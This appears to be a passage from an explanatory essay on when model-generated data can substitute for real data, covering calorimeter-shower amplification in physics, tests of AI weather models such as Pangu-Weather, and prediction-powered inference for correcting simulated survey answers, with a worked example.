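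They also make the practical objection that a physicist can't report an accurate margin of error without knowing how much real data the generated data can replace. Butter and colleagues could calculate this because they had chosen the true distribution, but in a real experiment nobody knows it.

### Later estimates of the gain

Bieringer, Butter and colleagues (*Calomplification*, 2022) repeated the experiment with simulated photon showers. They trained a network on 1,000 Geant4 showers, used it to generate a million more, and took 218,000 further Geant4 showers as a stand-in for the true distribution. For the fine details of how energy varies between showers, the generated data were as accurate as a sample of at least 50,000 Geant4 showers. For the position of a shower's centre, they were as accurate as a sample of more than 10,000. For broad features such as an average, they were no better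 than the original 1,000. The network also outperformed two standard smoothing methods, so its inductive bias seems to suit showers.

In *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, the physicists Watts and Crow (2024) propose a general limit in which the number of useful generated events is at most the number of training events to the power 1.5, or about 32,000 for 1,000 training events. They derive it from the range of interval widths that give a good histogram. Narrower intervals mostly show random noise, and wider ones hide the shape of the distribution. They also note that generating more events reveals no finer detail than the training data did. The limit is doubtful as a universal rule because it doesn't depend on the generation method. A method that starts with the right bell curve has more information than a histogram does, and in the earlier example it did as well as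 70,000 real points.

Bahl and colleagues try to answer the practical objection by estimating the gain without knowing the true distribution. One of their methods trains several networks and compares the probabilities they assign to the same region. If those probabilities vary less from network to network than the share of real points in the region would vary from sample to sample, the generated data are worth more than the training data for that region.

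They applied this method and a stricter one to simulated collisions that produce pairs of top quarks. The stricter method uses a classifier to look for any difference between generated and real events. For about 500,000 collisions without extra jets (sprays of particles), the generated data were worth at most about a tenth of the training data overall. But in a high-energy region that contained fewer than one in a thousand events, the best network's data were worth about twice as much as the training data. In the outermost twentieth of an artificial ring-shaped distribution, where data were also sparse, the networks had not learned the shape correctly, and the generated data were worth less than the training data.

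Comparing networks with one another can't reveal an error they all share. Bell curves fitted to several samples from the Laplace distribution, for example, would agree closely and all be wrong. Bahl and colleagues assume that their networks are flexible enough to avoid this problem, and where they had extra data to check against, their estimates were mostly about right. A user without extra data has to rely on that assumption.

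### Weather models and imposed disturbances

Weather forecasters use models to predict how a particular state of the atmosphere will develop. Most AI weather models learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere, predicts its state usually 6 to 24 hours later, and repeats this step for longer forecasts. By many common measures, these models now outperform the best physics-based ones while using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

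Such a model might have learned which weather patterns tend to follow others without learning how one part of the atmosphere affects another. Hakim and Masanam's *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) describes four experiments that added a local disturbance to the atmosphere in Pangu-Weather, a widely studied AI model. They expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents this. Instead, it developed and spread in a physically realistic way, and they concluded that the model encodes realistic physics for these cases. This is good evidence that the model responds to disturbances as the real atmosphere would, although the experiments tested only four of the many that can occur.

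Pangu-Weather does much worse with very small disturbances. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, because they begin in small, fast processes such as individual storm clouds and spread from there to larger scales. Selz and Craig found that this butterfly effect is missing from Pangu-Weather, and later from other kinds of AI weather model. Errors in these models grow at about the same rate whatever their size.

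How fast small errors grow determines how far ahead anyone could ever forecast. If errors double every day, whatever their size, each halving of the measurement error keeps the forecast useful for one more day, so better instruments could extend forecasts without limit. But if smaller errors grow faster, the first halving might add a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, which never adds up to more than two days. A weather service could therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of better instruments if it relied on an AI model that misses this faster growth. For larger errors, AI models and physics-based ones behave alike, so the same AI model could still be a good guide to how uncertain an ordinary forecast is.

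Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found another sign that these models do not follow the physics step by step. They trained a network to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Applied repeatedly, it gave useful reconstructions up to 6.5 days back, while the matching forecast model was useful up to 9.1 days ahead. A physics-based model run backwards would fail almost immediately, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly.

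They trace both results to what the training data leave out. ERA5 omits the smallest and fastest processes, so a network trained on it learns their usual effect on large-scale weather but not how they amplify errors. They tested this explanation on Lorenz 96, a standard set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. As with the planetary orbits, the more accurate networks were less faithful to the process. Networks that received only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every step showed rapid growth of small errors, much like the real equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

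The official versions of Pangu-Weather follow the same pattern. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues switched from the version that advances 24 hours per step to the one that advances one hour, small errors grew much faster, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz experiment because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. It also produced too much variation at small scales, and the researchers do not claim it shows the true butterfly effect.

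### Storms outside the record

Forecasts matter most for extreme weather, which is rare in the training data. In 2025, Sun and colleagues trained weather models on data without strong tropical cyclones. These models failed to forecast the strongest storms, but models whose training data included such storms in other ocean basins did better. This suggests that the models could generalize from strong storms in one basin to strong storms in another, but not from weaker storms to stronger ones.

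*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which cites this work as a reason for concern, tested three recent models (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN) on 178 tropical cyclones. Each model produces many possible forecasts instead of one. The study used the same kind of score as Li and Wang's corrected score for videos, which rewards a realistic range of outcomes. Both operational models in the study outperformed the leading European physics-based system, by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe.

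This is encouraging, but these models had plenty of cyclones to learn from, so it doesn't show that they can extrapolate to stronger ones. The models' cyclones also stayed close in intensity to those in ERA5, even after further training on another data set. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 kilometres, which blurs the core of an intense storm. A forecaster who needs the peak wind speed has to allow for this blurring, even when a model matches its training data well.

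Good average accuracy can also hide poor forecasts of unusual storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models did, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Some researchers want to use AI models to produce storms that nobody has observed, for example to help emergency planners and insurers. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to its initial conditions that would make a weather model turn it west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012 before it hit the US east coast. The resulting storm followed a path like Sandy's, but its lowest air pressure was more than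 20 hPa lower, which indicates a more intense storm.

The storm may be possible, but no observation can confirm it. The search also selects whatever changes produce the desired storm in the model, and the model may respond wrongly to some of them. An insurer would have more reason to trust the result if a physics-based model produced a similar storm from the same starting conditions.

### Correcting a model with a few real answers

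All these tests try to establish where a model is reliable. A user who has some real data can instead measure the model's average error and subtract it. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues turned this idea into a general statistical method that makes no assumptions about how the model works. They demonstrated it on data from fields including astronomy, genomics and ecology.

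Suppose the social network company has profiles of 10,000 users and asks a language model how each would answer a yes-or-no question, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. It also puts the question to 200 real users and asks the model to predict their answers. The corrected estimate is

estimate = (average of the 10,000 simulated answers) + (average of real answer − simulated answer for the 200 people).

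The 10,000 simulated answers average 0.62. For the 200 people, the model's answers average 0.60 and the real ones 0.52, so the model overestimates by 0.08 on average. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54.

The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√(variance of simulated answers / 10,000 + variance of the model's errors / 200).

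If the errors have a variance of 0.16, meaning the model is wrong about roughly one person in six, this comes to about 0.029. The first term hardly matters because 10,000 is so large.

| Data used | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated answers | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| 200 real answers | 0.52 | 0.035 |
| Both, with the correction | 0.54 | 0.029 |

The estimate from the simulated answers alone has the smallest standard error but is probably the furthest from the truth, because that standard error covers only chance variation in the simulated answers, not the difference between the model and the people. With the correction, the company gets about the same precision as it would from 300 real answers, so the 10,000 simulated answers save it about 100 interviews. A million more simulated answers would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200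 measured errors.

A bad model can make the estimate less precise. If its answers were unrelated to what people think, the variance of its errors would be about 0.5 and the standard error about 0.05, compared with 0.035 from the 200 people alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying all the model's answers, in both parts of the formula, by a weight λ chosen from the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the real answers. For a useless model, the best λ is close to 0, so the company loses almost no precision by trying it.

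The method makes no assumptions about the model, but it depends on how the company collects the data. The 200 people must be a random sample of the same population as the 10,000 profiles. If only enthusiastic users reply to the survey, the measured error of 0.08 applies to enthusiastic users and may be wrong for everyone else. The company must also ask the model about both groups in the same way, and the model must not have learned from the 200 people's answers. Otherwise its errors on those people would be unusually small, so the correction would be too small. 200 answers are plenty for estimating an average, but too few to learn much about an opinion that one user in a thousand holds.

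For the same reason, the method can't correct predictions about an intervention that nobody has tried. Suppose the company wants to know how many users would be satisfied if it stopped ranking posts, and the model predicts 0.70. Subtracting the old error gives 0.62, but this assumes that the model makes the same error with and without ranking. The company can't test that assumption with the 200 answers, because everyone who gave them was using the ranked version. As with the two coins, more data of the same kind would not help. Forecasters have the same problem with a storm stronger than any on record, because they have no real outcomes to compare with the model's predictions.

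The company could get the missing data from a small trial. If it switched off ranking for 200 randomly chosen users and then asked them the question, it could measure the model's error under the new conditions and correct its predictions for everyone else. But these users would still be reading posts by people whose feeds were ranked, so the trial could miss effects that appear only when ranking stops for everyone.
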